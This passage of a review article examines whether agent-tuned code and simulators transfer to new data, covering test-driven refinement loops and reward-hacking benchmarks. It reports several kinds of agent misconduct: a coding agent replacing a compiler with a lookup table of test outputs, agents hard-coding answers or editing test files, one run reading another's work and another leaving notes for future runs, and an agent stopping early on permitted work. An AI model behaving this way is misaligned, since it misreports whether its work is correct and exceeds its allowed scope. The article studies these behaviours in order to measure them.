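The held-out datasets were also not entirely independent of the tuning. Zara1 and Zara2 show the same street, so one remained among the tuning scenes when the other was held out. The researchers chose the 70% share of random parents by comparing final errors at several settings, but did not state which scenes those errors came from. The prompt names ETH-UCY, and the LLM may have learned from published papers which methods do well on it. These factors are unlikely to explain an improvement as large as the one on ETH, but they could matter for a gain of 1 cm.

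### A new dataset filmed by drones

The second test used the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows people from above on a university campus. Neither the evolution nor the training of the networks had used it. The ranking changed considerably:

| Method | ADE on held-out ETH-UCY data (m) | ADE on Stanford data (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved programs | 0.35 | 12.59 |
| EigenTrajectory (neural network) | 0.21 | 14.55 |
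| CVM-S (simple rule) | 0.47 | 16.28 |
| MoFlow (neural network) | 0.20 | 17.14 |
| Constant velocity | 0.52 | 18.82 |
| Trajectron++ (neural network) | 0.31 | 46.84 |

MoFlow had the lowest error on ETH-UCY, but on the Stanford data its error was higher than that of CVM-S, a simple hand-written rule. Part of the evolved programs' success therefore seems to come from the general strength of simple rules. Evolution still helped, since the programs' error was 23% lower than that of CVM-S. Compared with EigenTrajectory, the best neural network in this test, their ADE was 13% lower and their FDE 7% lower. The paper's introduction claims an improvement of over 20% against both hand-written rules and neural networks, which is true for CVM-S and MoFlow but not for EigenTrajectory.

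The programs had lower average error than EigenTrajectory whichever four ETH-UCY datasets were used for tuning. Their error ranged from 12.22 to 13.10 pixels across the five combinations, while EigenTrajectory's was never below 14.31. This is weaker evidence than five independent tests would give, because any two combinations share three datasets and all five tests used the same Stanford footage.

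This test included only three hand-written rules and three networks, compared with seven and eight in the first. It also included no method trained on Stanford data, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy was lost through the change of location. The result for Trajectron++ is also suspicious, because its error is two and a half times that of constant velocity. The network may have received positions on a scale it had not been trained on, in which case its error is poor evidence of how well it had learned to predict pedestrians.

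If programs evolved on the Stanford data also beat networks on ETH-UCY, it would be harder to argue that the Stanford footage just suits programs of this kind. The August version refers to such an experiment in its appendix, but the appendix does not contain one.

### What one of the programs does

The program printed for Zara1 is about 150 lines long, and its code suggests why it might work elsewhere. It makes 14 of its 20 guesses by averaging the last five steps instead of copying the last one. If $p_T$ is a person's latest position, the estimated step is

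$$\bar v=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{4}e^{-\lambda k}\,(p_{T-k}-p_{T-k-1})}{\sum_{k=0}^{4}e^{-\lambda k}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0.1 and 0.3, so recent steps count more. The program then adds small random changes in speed and direction.

Averaging helps wherever the recorded positions are noisy. Suppose each coordinate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The seed program multiplies the last step by 12, so the error at the final position is about 35 cm. Averaging with $\lambda=0.2$ reduces it to about 10 cm, but also makes the program slower to react when somebody turns. Neither effect depends on where the recording took place.

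Three more guesses follow straight lines at random angles to the current direction. According to the paper, two others avoid collisions by pushing people apart when they come within about a metre of each other. However, the printed constants make this push so weak that one neighbour can shift a person by at most 6 mm over the whole 4.8 seconds. The same line of code also reduces everyone's speed by 10% per frame, so these two guesses mainly describe people slowing down. The last guess combines a gentler slowdown with more random variation. A reader can find the mismatch between the collision code and the paper's description because the program is short, which supports the researchers' case for readable code.

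All of these rules start from the person's own recent movement. The program contains no map and no fixed positions, so if the whole scene were moved or rotated, its predictions would move or rotate with it, apart from the random variation. A neural network trained on a few streets can learn that people at a certain spot tend to turn left, which is useful there but harmful elsewhere. A short program also has little room to store such details. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. One such test would be to compare short evolved programs with long ones.

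The program contains constants that depend on the unit of length. The widest angle for the three straight-line guesses is 0.13 radians plus 0.05 times the average distance that people move per frame. For people who move 0.5 metres per frame, the limit is about 9 degrees to either side. If the same program received positions in pixels and people moved 10 pixels per frame, the limit would be 36 degrees. The researchers report the Stanford errors in pixels but don't state which unit the programs received.

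If the programs received pixels, they spread some of their guesses much more widely on the Stanford data than on the data they had evolved on. Best-of-20 scoring can reward a wider spread, so part of the advantage could come simply from the units. Running the same programs on the same footage in both units would show whether it does.

### A localisation system and fourteen flights

The programs in *TrajEvo* are small and start from a simple seed. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much larger program to improve. Their system, Praxist, runs several agents in parallel and passes findings from one generation to the next. In the case study on FAST-LIVO2, which uses a laser scanner and a camera, the score was the ATE on recorded drone flights from the NTU-VIRAL benchmark.

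The agents found a way to skip camera images that add little. Each laser point that lands on a known surface fixes the drone's position in the direction that the surface faces. If $n_i$ is that direction for point $i$, written as a vector of length 1, the new code computes

$$o_{\min}=\lambda_{\min}\Big(\sum_i n_i n_i^{\top}\Big),$$

the smallest eigenvalue of the sum, which shows how well the laser fixes the least certain direction. Suppose a drone flies along a corridor, and 100 laser points hit the side walls, 100 hit the floor and 2 hit the distant end wall. The smallest eigenvalue is 2, because hardly anything fixes the drone's position along the corridor, so the program needs the camera. With 80 points on the end wall it would be 80, and the program could skip the image. The code never skips more than three images in a row. On one flight, it skipped 74.9% of the images when the laser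 fixed the position well and 0.3% when it did not.

Average ATE across 14 flights fell by 47%, from 0.0937 m to 0.0501 m, but Li and colleagues trace nearly all of this drop to a change in timestamps. The original program labels each position with the time it publishes the result, and the new version uses the time of the laser measurement. The scoring script uses these labels to match estimated positions with true ones. If a drone flies at 2 metres per second and the label is 40 milliseconds late, a perfect estimate appears to be 8 cm off. The alignment cannot remove this error when the drone changes direction.

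To check, the researchers kept the path fixed and switched only the timestamp setting, which changed the error by a factor of 1.74 to 1.80. When they matched the positions again under a single rule, for the ten flights where this was possible without interpolation, the average difference between the two versions was 0.09%. They therefore claim no gain in accuracy, only that the new version takes 72% less time to process camera images at about the same accuracy. The reduction is 22% when laser processing is included, because its time hardly changed.

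A test on held-out flights would not have exposed the timestamp problem. The change lowered the measured error on 13 of the 14 flights and barely affected it on the other, so it would probably have lowered the error on new flights too. An unattended loop could have kept the change and reported a large improvement with no transfer gap, even though the drone's estimated path was no better. The problem showed up only in a comparison that changed the timestamps and nothing else.

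Li and colleagues report all 14 flights in the case study together and do not identify any that were kept out of the search. Unless some were, the results cannot show that the new code's rule for skipping images preserves accuracy in a new place. The reduction in camera processing ranged from 43% to 82% between flights, so it could also be quite different elsewhere. In a separate case study on landing rockets, the same researchers state that the agents reused the test conditions during the search and warn that this may have caused overfitting.

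The names of the 14 flights suggest that they come from six sites, so one way to test transfer would be to repeat the search with all flights from one site withheld for testing. The numbering also has gaps (there is a tnp_03 but no tnp_01), which suggests that NTU-VIRAL contains more flights. Testing the finished code on those would take less compute than repeating the search, but it would be a weaker test of transfer if they come from the same sites.

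Tuning without an LLM has the same weakness. Milijas, Martinez-de Dios and Bogdan (2026), in *Parameter Sensitivity Analysis for Aerial LiDAR-Inertial Odometries in low-altitude flights*, tried every combination of selected settings for two tracking programs that use a laser scanner and motion sensors. They did this for 60 pairings of flight and scanner, some from NTU-VIRAL. Their recommended settings came within 5 cm of the lowest error in 94% of cases, but they measured this on the same recordings they had used to choose the settings. They also point out that settings tuned for one environment often fail in another.

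### Choosing the settings during the flight

The visual-odometry study, *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, provides a comparison without an LLM. Its policy, a small neural network, adjusts the program's settings during each recording based on the current camera image and how many points the program has recently tracked. It sets how distinct a point must be before the program tracks it, how large an image patch to compare between frames, and how far a point may stray before the program discards it.

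The researchers trained this network on 68,000 frames from computer-generated environments. The reward was not trajectory error. It combined the quality of the tracking, the spread of the points over the image and the computing time. The tracking part was

$$r_{\text{track}}=Q-3S^2-5F.$$

Each tracked point has a quality between 0 and 1 that falls as its error grows, and $Q$ is the average quality. The sum of the qualities is the effective number of points. $S$ is the shortfall below 30 effective points, as a fraction of 30. $F$ is 1 if there are fewer than 8 effective points and 0 otherwise.

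The last two terms keep a program from exploiting the reward by tracking only a few points. If it keeps five points and tracks them perfectly, $Q$ is 1, but the total is −6.1. With 60 points that are each off by 2 pixels, $Q$ is 0.51 and there is no penalty, so the total is 0.51. Without the penalties, the five perfect points would score higher, even though five points are a poor basis for estimating a camera's motion.

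The researchers then ran the network on three real datasets (EuRoC, TUM-VI and UZH-FPV) without further tuning and compared it with a single fixed group of settings optimised for the same objective. The network's average ATE was 3.8% to 8.7% lower and its running time 51.5% to 57.2% lower. The gain in accuracy is small, less than 1 cm for an ATE of 10 cm, but the network achieved it on real recordings after training on artificial ones. ATE improved even though the reward did not include it, so good tracking was a useful proxy for a good path here.

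A fixed group of settings used on three different datasets is a fairly weak baseline. Engineers often use settings already tuned for a particular dataset, and these may well have a lower error than the network. That would not show that the hand-tuned settings transfer better, because whoever chose them had access to recordings from that dataset, possibly the same ones used in the test, and those recordings count as tuning scenes. Such settings are useful for estimating how much accuracy could still be gained, as the fish simulators tuned on all eight frequencies were. To test transfer fairly, an engineer could tune the settings on some EuRoC flights and test them on others, or use the EuRoC settings unchanged on TUM-VI. The second test is closer to what the network had to do.

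## What does refining code against tests show?

Refinement loops are also common in ordinary programming, where the feedback comes from tests instead of trajectory error. A test runs the program on one input and compares its output with the correct one. Researchers can write many tests, hide some from the agent, and measure how often a program that passes every visible test fails the hidden ones. They can also read the program to find out why it failed.

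### From a failed test to the next attempt

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the size of the turn, in degrees, between two compass headings $a$ and $b$. It sees three tests, and a fourth is hidden. Its first version returns $b-a$. The test script reports that for headings 90 and 45 the function returned −45 instead of 45. This message goes into the prompt along with the code, and the model changes the function to return $|b-a|$. All three visible tests now pass, and the loop ends.

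| Headings | Correct answer | First version, $b-a$ | Second version, absolute value | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 and 45 | 45 | −45 | 45 | 45 |
| 200 and 170 | 30 | −30 | 30 | 30 |
| 350 and 10 (hidden) | 20 | −340 | 340 | 0 |

The second version fails whenever the shorter turn crosses north. The function should return the smaller of $|b-a|$ and $360-|b-a|$, but the feedback did not indicate this. The hard-coded program in the last column stores the three visible answers and returns 0 for everything else. It gets the same test results as the second version, three passes and one failure, even though the second version is right for three quarters of all pairs of headings.

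The model uses visible tests to find and repair errors in its program. Because the program has been revised to pass those tests, they can't be used to evaluate the result, just as tuning scenes can't be used to evaluate a tuned agent. If the engineer makes the fourth test visible too, the model can either correct the rule or store a fourth answer. The engineer then needs another hidden test, such as 5 and 355, to find out which it did.

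*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) distinguishes feedback collected after a run, such as a wrong output, from more detailed feedback about the program's intermediate states during the run. The paper studies tests that the model writes itself, so an engineer doesn't have to supply them. However, a model that calculates the turn from 350 to 10 degrees as 340 degrees instead of 20 will write a test that confirms its mistake.

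### What the early loops showed

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had a model write a program, explain it in words and revise it using the explanation and any test results. On MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems with three tests each, the model saw only one of the tests. On TransCoder, where it translated C++ functions into Python, it saw all ten tests for each function and stopped when they all passed. Test feedback raised accuracy on these two sets by up to 12%. When the model wrote database queries without any tests, the gain was 2% to 3%.

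The TransCoder result is harder to interpret because the same tests guided and evaluated the repair, so a hard-coded translation would have counted as correct. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by having the model write its own tests and using the benchmark's tests only to check the final program. After each failure, the model wrote a short note about what had gone wrong, and the next prompt included the last few notes. This loop solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone, a difference of about 18 functions.

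A refinement loop makes several attempts, so beating a single attempt does not show that the feedback helped. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of independent attempts. At least one of four attempts will succeed 87% of the time, and good tests can identify it without any repair. A fair comparison gives the loop and independent sampling the same number of attempts. Chen and colleagues report that their loop matched or beat models that generated more than ten times as many programs, which suggests that feedback helped more than extra attempts on those problems.

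Shinn and colleagues also tried their loop on factual questions. After each attempt, a grader with the correct answers marked the agent's answers right or wrong, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. Ordinary use has no such grader, and a model that reviews all its answers can change some correct ones to wrong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the review corrects 10 wrong answers but spoils 12 right ones. The total falls to 58. With the same 10 corrections, retrying only the wrong answers would have raised it to 70.

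These experiments used models from 2023 and programs of a few dozen lines at most. Recent agents write systems of tens of thousands of lines and often pass nearly every visible test, so researchers now study how well passing those tests indicates that the code is correct.

### Whole systems built against visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format (1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test combines them in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes every test.

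In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the loop chose which version to develop further. The gap grew with the size of the task, never exceeding 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines but reaching 100 on those over 25,000. In the paper's fitted trend, the gap that one run in ten exceeds grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

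Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but that name is too strong for much of it. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time and its faults are independent. It passes 95% of the tests that need one feature, but only 86% of those that need three and 60% of those that need ten. A gap of 35 points can therefore appear without any reward hacking, and larger systems have more features that must work together. In trajectory terms, the hidden tests are a different kind of scene from the tuning scenes.

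The researchers read the programs and found few deliberate exploits, which supports this. More often, an agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces did not share information. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table.

The clearest exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

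Even rare hard-coding can therefore do harm. If one candidate in 50 is hard-coded, a search through 100 independent candidates has an 87% chance of producing at least one hard-coded candidate, which can easily have the best score.

Showing the agent more of the requirements had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap in the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but that is only about three of the task's 11 hidden tests. In the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly changed. They suggest that added tests help when the agent is capable of the work but had no signal that it was needed. A gap can also shrink because the larger visible suite is harder to pass, so the hidden pass rate is the better measure.

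Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that an earlier project had built with Claude under human supervision. Its developers had used a suite of more than 900 programs designed to strain compilers, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones, such as a call with three arguments to a function that takes two. The developers' suite contained only valid programs, so it tested only part of what a compiler should do.

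The 83.3% overstates performance on new tests, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite the developers had used. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed about 66% of the other 149.

### Honest failures, shortcuts and stored answers

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, examined how often agents cheat when it is easy. They gave three coding agents 154 difficult contest problems. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them, while up to ten tests per problem stayed hidden. The researchers then read the programs that automatic checks had flagged. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the results were as follows:

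| Outcome (% of problems) | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Shortcut that suits many of the tests | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Edited or deleted the test files | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |

Most failures were honest mistakes. Google's Gemini deleted files, but this was mostly harmless too, since it did so after its correct programs had passed, apparently to tidy up.

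Shortcuts fall between honest partial solutions and hard-coding. For example, a program might search every possibility when the input is small and return 0 when it is large, because 0 is usually right. Such a program can be useful if the agent states the program's limits, but misleading if the agent reports only that the tests pass.

Hidden tests did not separate these categories well. Nine programs passed all the visible tests of a sound problem but failed at least one hidden test. Four of them were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a rare case, three were shortcuts and two were hard-coded. Three other shortcuts also passed every hidden test, because the tests covered too few cases. An LLM that read the problem and the code did better. GPT-5, used this way, caught all the cheating on the sound problems and wrongly flagged one honest program, but the whole study contained only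 12 true cases of cheating.

The three agents used models from 2025. Gabor and colleagues later tested newer models in a common setup and found no clear trend in cheating over time across developers, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that cheating may have moved to harder problems instead of becoming rarer. The cheating rate also depends on the task. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) found that Codex hard-coded 19 to 41 answers in each of three runs, while Claude Code hard-coded none.

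### When the test is wrong

A test can also reject correct code. Suppose the compass function has to return the direction of the shorter turn as well as its size. For headings of 0 and 180, left and right are both correct, but a test may accept only "right". Gabor and colleagues found nine problems in their set where the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

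Agents hard-coded far more often on these problems. Codex did so on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. With so few problems, these rates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for four out of nine is 14% to 79%. Some of this hard-coding was fairly innocent. In one case, the tests required a different number of decimal places for each answer, following no rule. Claude calculated the answers properly and then adjusted the printed digits to match the known outputs. GPT-5 flagged this as cheating, but the researchers disagreed.

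Hidden tests are therefore also a proxy for correctness. If 5 of 100 hidden tests reject correct code, a perfect program scores 95. A program that scores 98 must have passed at least three of those faulty tests, so its higher score is a reason to suspect it.

ImpossibleBench creates such conflicts deliberately. Its designers altered tests to contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by breaking the rules. According to Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 did so on around 0% of the benchmark's contest problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on around 5%. They suggest that models are more likely to hard-code an alternative correct answer, as in their own nine problems, than a wrong one. They also note that in many of the ImpossibleBench violations, the model corrected the faulty test. The instructions forbade this, but an engineer might well have welcomed it.

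### Physics code that runs but is wrong

For programs that simulate motion, an error message may be the only automatic feedback. *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on turning descriptions, such as a ball bouncing on a trampoline, into code for the Genesis physics engine. Experts wrote 436 physical checks for the 200 test descriptions. One requires the ball's first rebound to reach 60% to 95% of the height it fell from.

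The researchers' own system divides the work among three specially trained copies of one model. A generator writes the program. If it crashes, an error corrector receives the code and the error message and gets up to three attempts to repair it. Once the program runs, a refiner adjusts its physical parameters. Removing either of the last two agents lowered the results:

| System | Total score (out of 100) | Physical checks passed (%) |
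|---|---|---|
| All three agents | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| Without the error corrector | 55.9 | 52.8 |
| Without the refiner | 58.4 | 59.8 |

The corrector appears to matter more for the physics than the refiner does, but a crashed program counts as failing every check, so part of the corrector's contribution is that more programs run. The refiner works only on programs that already run, so its 10.8-point contribution is better evidence of improved physics.

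The corrector acts only after a crash, so it doesn't fix programs that run without an error message but simulate the wrong physics. For example, a ball with a bounciness above 1 rises higher after each bounce, but the program can still finish normally. Such errors are common. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet programs that ran passed only 35.3% of the checks on quantities such as momentum and energy, though that model dates from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

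Xie and colleagues conclude that targeted correction matters more than repeated refinement. Their results show at least as clearly that training matters. With three untrained agents, the system scored 33.7, only 6.1 points more than a single copy of the same model. Training the agents on the benchmark's examples, including 520 corrected errors, raised the score to 67.2.

Correction without special training improved the score only slightly. Three rounds raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 35.9 to 39.8. Choosing the best of five independent attempts, judged by how well the video matched the description, gave 40.4. Both methods generate a similar number of programs, up to four with three corrections and five with independent attempts, so the feedback helped no more here than extra attempts did.

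The benchmark also tests transfer to a second physics engine, MuJoCo. On 120 of the descriptions, the system trained on Genesis scored 66.3 in Genesis and 41.2 in MuJoCo. After 250 examples matching Genesis commands to MuJoCo commands, its MuJoCo score rose to 58.3. About two thirds of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar commands.

### Training on corrected mistakes

A model could also learn to correct itself. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 models on thousands of invented text-based tasks. For each task, GPT-4o wrote both the game's replies and the turns of a player who makes mistakes and corrects them after reading those replies. The training taught the models to imitate the corrections but not the mistakes.

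The researchers tested the result in five environments that had supplied no training data. They compared it with Agent-FLAN, an earlier method whose training data came partly from one of the five, a set of household tasks called ALFWorld. These are the success rates in percent for models with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
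| Llama 3 Instruct (Meta's general-purpose version) | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

Agent-FLAN was best in ALFWorld, the environment it had trained on, and worse than AgentRefine in the other four. It had also learned ALFWorld's wording. When Fu and colleagues described the same actions in other words, its success rate fell to an average of 31% over five rewordings, and to 1.5% for one of them. AgentRefine stayed between 45% and 55%, but it had never trained on ALFWorld and so had no wording to memorise. Its stability may therefore not come from the corrections.

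A better test of the corrections is to train on similar invented tasks without mistakes. In an experiment with 8,000 training examples, leaving out the mistakes and corrections lowered success from 21.7% to 11.7% on PDDL's planning problems and from 37.1% to 30.4% on BabyAI, but hardly changed it on ALFWorld. This suggests practice at correcting mistakes helps in some new environments.

The benefit over a good general-purpose model is doubtful. At 70 billion parameters, AgentRefine equalled Llama 3 Instruct in ALFWorld and did worse in the other four environments, scoring 17.7% against 42.2% in SciWorld. Both started from the same base model, but Meta trained Llama 3 Instruct far more broadly. Training on corrected mistakes carried over better than training in one environment, but broad training seems to have carried over better still.

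### A pass mark and a distance

A loop that minimises trajectory error can select a copy of the recorded path for the same reason that the compiler search kept its table. Detailed feedback can make this copying possible even when the agent cannot open the file that holds the path. The test script in EvilGenie printed the correct output after a failure, so an agent could collect the answers one by one. A script that returns only a single average error does not reveal the recorded path, but if it returns the difference between the simulated and recorded positions at every time step, the agent can recover the whole path by subtracting those differences from its own.

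Faulty tests also have a counterpart in the drone study, where late timestamps made accurate positions look wrong. Goodhart's law applies to both test results and distances. The main difference is that a test gives a pass or a fail on a stated requirement, while a distance can nearly always be lowered a little further. Once the compass function passes, no further change can raise its score on that test, and a loop like that of Chen and colleagues stops when every test has passed. But even a simulator with the right physics will have some error, because the recording contains noise, so an agent can keep lowering the distance by fitting that noise.

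An engineer can set a pass mark for ending the loop, such as an error below 3 cm in every tuning scene. The agent can still use the size of the error to guide its changes, because candidates with errors of 40 cm and 4 cm both fail, although the second is much closer. The pass mark doesn't prevent hard-coding, because a copied path would meet it easily.

The SpecBench paper includes an earlier set of experiments by Zhao and colleagues that used scores closer to trajectory error. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. They saw how fast each program ran by itself, while a hidden test measured how fast a whole AI model trained with it. The share of tasks with a gain in the speed the agents saw but none on the hidden test was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100.

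Two things other than cheating may have contributed to this rise. A task counts only once its visible score has improved, and more tasks are likely to have reached that point by step 100. The real gain may also be too small to measure. If a program takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only 0.5% faster, which noise could easily hide. Either way, the visible score kept improving in many tasks without a measurable benefit to the user.

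The researchers also asked the agent to check, after each improvement, whether it was exploiting the score. The share of runs with a visible gain without a real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics programs, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten contest problems with numerical scores.

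## What happens when agents pursue a numerical score for many rounds?

In the first few rounds of a refinement loop, an agent usually fixes faults that affect many cases. Later improvements are smaller, and the agent can look for a better general rule or add special treatment for the few cases that still fail. Experiments from 2026 ran agents for five to several hundred rounds and then tested the results on new data. Most of the early gains carried over, but some of the later ones did not, and a few made the result worse than the starting program.

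### Two agents match recitations to verses

Askarbekuly and colleagues took a problem from their own app, which checks whether people have memorised the Quran correctly. Speech-recognition software turns a recitation into text, often with mistakes. The agents had to write a program that identifies the verses in the text, marks where each one begins, and rejects recordings that are not recitations. They could tune it on 258 real recordings.

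The score adds up three errors: the share of recitations whose verses the program gets wrong, the share of words it assigns to the wrong verse, and the share of non-recitations it fails to reject. A program that rejects everything scores 2, because it gets every verse and every word wrong but correctly rejects every non-recitation. Both agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, started from such a program. They had 30 rounds or one hour, whichever ran out first, and kept a change only if it lowered the score.

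| | Claude Code, three runs | Codex, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.088, 0.085, 0.062 | 0.006, 0.010, 0.005 |
| Rounds | 13, 12, 13 | 30, 16, 22 |
| Lines of code | 202, 292, 341 | 456, 387, 486 |
| Hard-coded verse numbers | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |

Codex's mean error was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078, but their programs were more alike than you would expect from these scores. All six runs arrived at the same general method. The programs standardise the spelling, use short sequences of words to find the right chapter, and then align the text with the verses. After 13 rounds, Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, which was already better than Claude Code's, but by less than a factor of ten.

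In later rounds, Codex wrote special cases for the remaining failures. One of its programs mapped a single garbled transcript directly to its verse. This was easy because the failure report printed the correct verse numbers after every miss. Deleting the stored answers and scoring the programs again would show how much of Codex's lead came from those answers. The table counts every six-digit verse number in the code, so its total may include a few legitimate constants.

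Claude Code refused to write rules for single recordings and described its remaining failures as unwinnable. It also stopped early, although the instructions allowed it to continue until about 15 rounds had passed without improvement. The instructions did not prohibit what Codex did.

Even a perfect program would have scored 0.008, because two recordings had inconsistent labels. Two of Codex's programs scored below 0.008, where a lower score no longer meant a more accurate program.

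### Four changes at once

The researchers then repeated the experiment with four changes:

- They kept 107 recordings for a final test and let the agents tune on the other 151.
- They removed the correct verse numbers from the failure reports.
- They told both agents about the held-out recordings and warned that memorised answers would not help there.
- They gave each run a fresh copy of the project, with no trace of other runs.

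The researchers made the last change after a Codex run read a Claude Code run's unfinished solution through the project's shared version history. Claude Code had also twice saved notes addressed to future runs. The researchers discarded and restarted the affected runs of the new experiment.

This time neither agent hard-coded any verse numbers. The researchers credit the warning in their conclusion, but they acknowledge in their discussion that the experiment cannot show this. Codex may have heeded the warning, or it may have stopped hard-coding because the reports no longer contained answers to copy. The held-out recordings can't have had an effect by themselves, because the agents never saw those scores and a stored answer would still have lowered the score they did see. To separate the explanations, the researchers could include the warning in some runs but leave the answers in the reports,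 and in other runs remove the answers but omit the warning.

| Run | Rounds | Score on tuning recordings | Held-out score without rejection errors | Full held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.088 | 0.588 |
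| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

On the full held-out score, Codex did worse on average than Claude Code (0.251 against 0.121) because of a single mistake. The held-out set contained only two non-recitations, so when the second Codex run accepted one of them, that added 0.5 to its score. For identifying and splitting the verses, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude Code still averaged 0.121.

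The same mistake distorts the transfer gap. The researchers had predicted a much larger gap for Codex than for Claude Code, and they found one (0.231 compared with 0.052). Without the one accepted recording, Codex's gap is about 0.065, only slightly larger than Claude Code's.

Codex's advantage on verses is also uncertain. Codex did better in seven of the nine possible pairings of a Codex run with a Claude Code run. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven 40% of the time.

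### Rounds that were mostly wasted

Codex's two longer runs did much better than its short run on the tuning score, but only slightly better on new recordings. The run that stopped after 8 rounds had a tuning score of 0.045, while the longer runs reached 0.008, which is more than 80% lower. On new recordings, leaving rejection errors aside, the short run scored 0.088 and the longer runs averaged 0.083, which is about 6% lower. With only three runs, the 6% difference may be due to chance.

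But the extra rounds did no visible harm, probably because the added code dealt with unusual patterns in particular recordings and so rarely affected anything else. Overfitting a simulator parameter can be more damaging. For example, a friction value that suits one smooth strip of table can make the prediction worse everywhere else.

Eight rounds may not always be enough. Claude Code's two shortest runs, with 7 and 8 rounds, had the highest held-out errors of the six, and its 12-round run did about as well as the best Codex run. A collaborator also ran two other coding agents under the new conditions. Cursor stopped after 5 to 9 rounds and had a held-out error of 0.273 on verses. Antigravity used 12 to 16 rounds and reached 0.125. These agents used different models, so the number of rounds may not explain the difference between them.

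The best program now runs in the app, replacing software that people had improved by hand over several months. On the held-out recordings, the new program scored 0.079 and the old software scored 0.760, where lower is better. Two thirds of the old software's score came from accepting one of the two non-recitations. On verses alone, the old software scored 0.26, so the new program's error was about a third of that. The 0.079 slightly understates the new program's error, because the researchers picked this program for its held-out result.

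### Strategies that fit in a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues studied much longer searches. An agent improved the training code for machine learning models on eight datasets, with tasks such as predicting income from census data, recognising images and modelling text. After each round, the agent saw the model's score on validation examples that it could not open. The researchers also scored the models on a holdout set that the agent never saw. Even in searches of several hundred rounds, the two scores stayed close on all eight datasets.

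The researchers attribute this to good strategies being compressible, meaning that a few words can convey them. In their test, an LLM summarised each improved version in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent wrote its own code from only the summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model beat the explorer's validation score or came within 5% of it. The summary did transmit something useful, because without it the fresh agent only reached the level of the explorer's first attempt.

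In one case, the explorer had trained a small language model using about 30 non-default settings. The summary abbreviated the number of layers, the optimiser, the batch size and a few other choices. With a 16-token summary, the fresh agents did as well as the explorer. They did much worse with an 8-token summary, which had no room for the batch size and two other settings.

This helps explain why long searches need not overfit. A 32-token prompt is too short to hold the 41 verse numbers in one of Codex's programs, even at one token each. If the fresh agent still matches the explorer, most of the explorer's gain must come from choices that don't depend on particular validation examples.

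The compressibility argument offers an explanation for what the researchers observed, but the formal guarantee behind it is much weaker. With 5,000 validation examples, the union bound for a 32-token prompt leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points. The guarantee also covers only the fresh agent's model, not the explorer's. A short description of a strategy is enough only if the reader already knows the parts. An LLM's training data includes a lot about image classifiers, but the LLM may need a longer description of an unusual robot.

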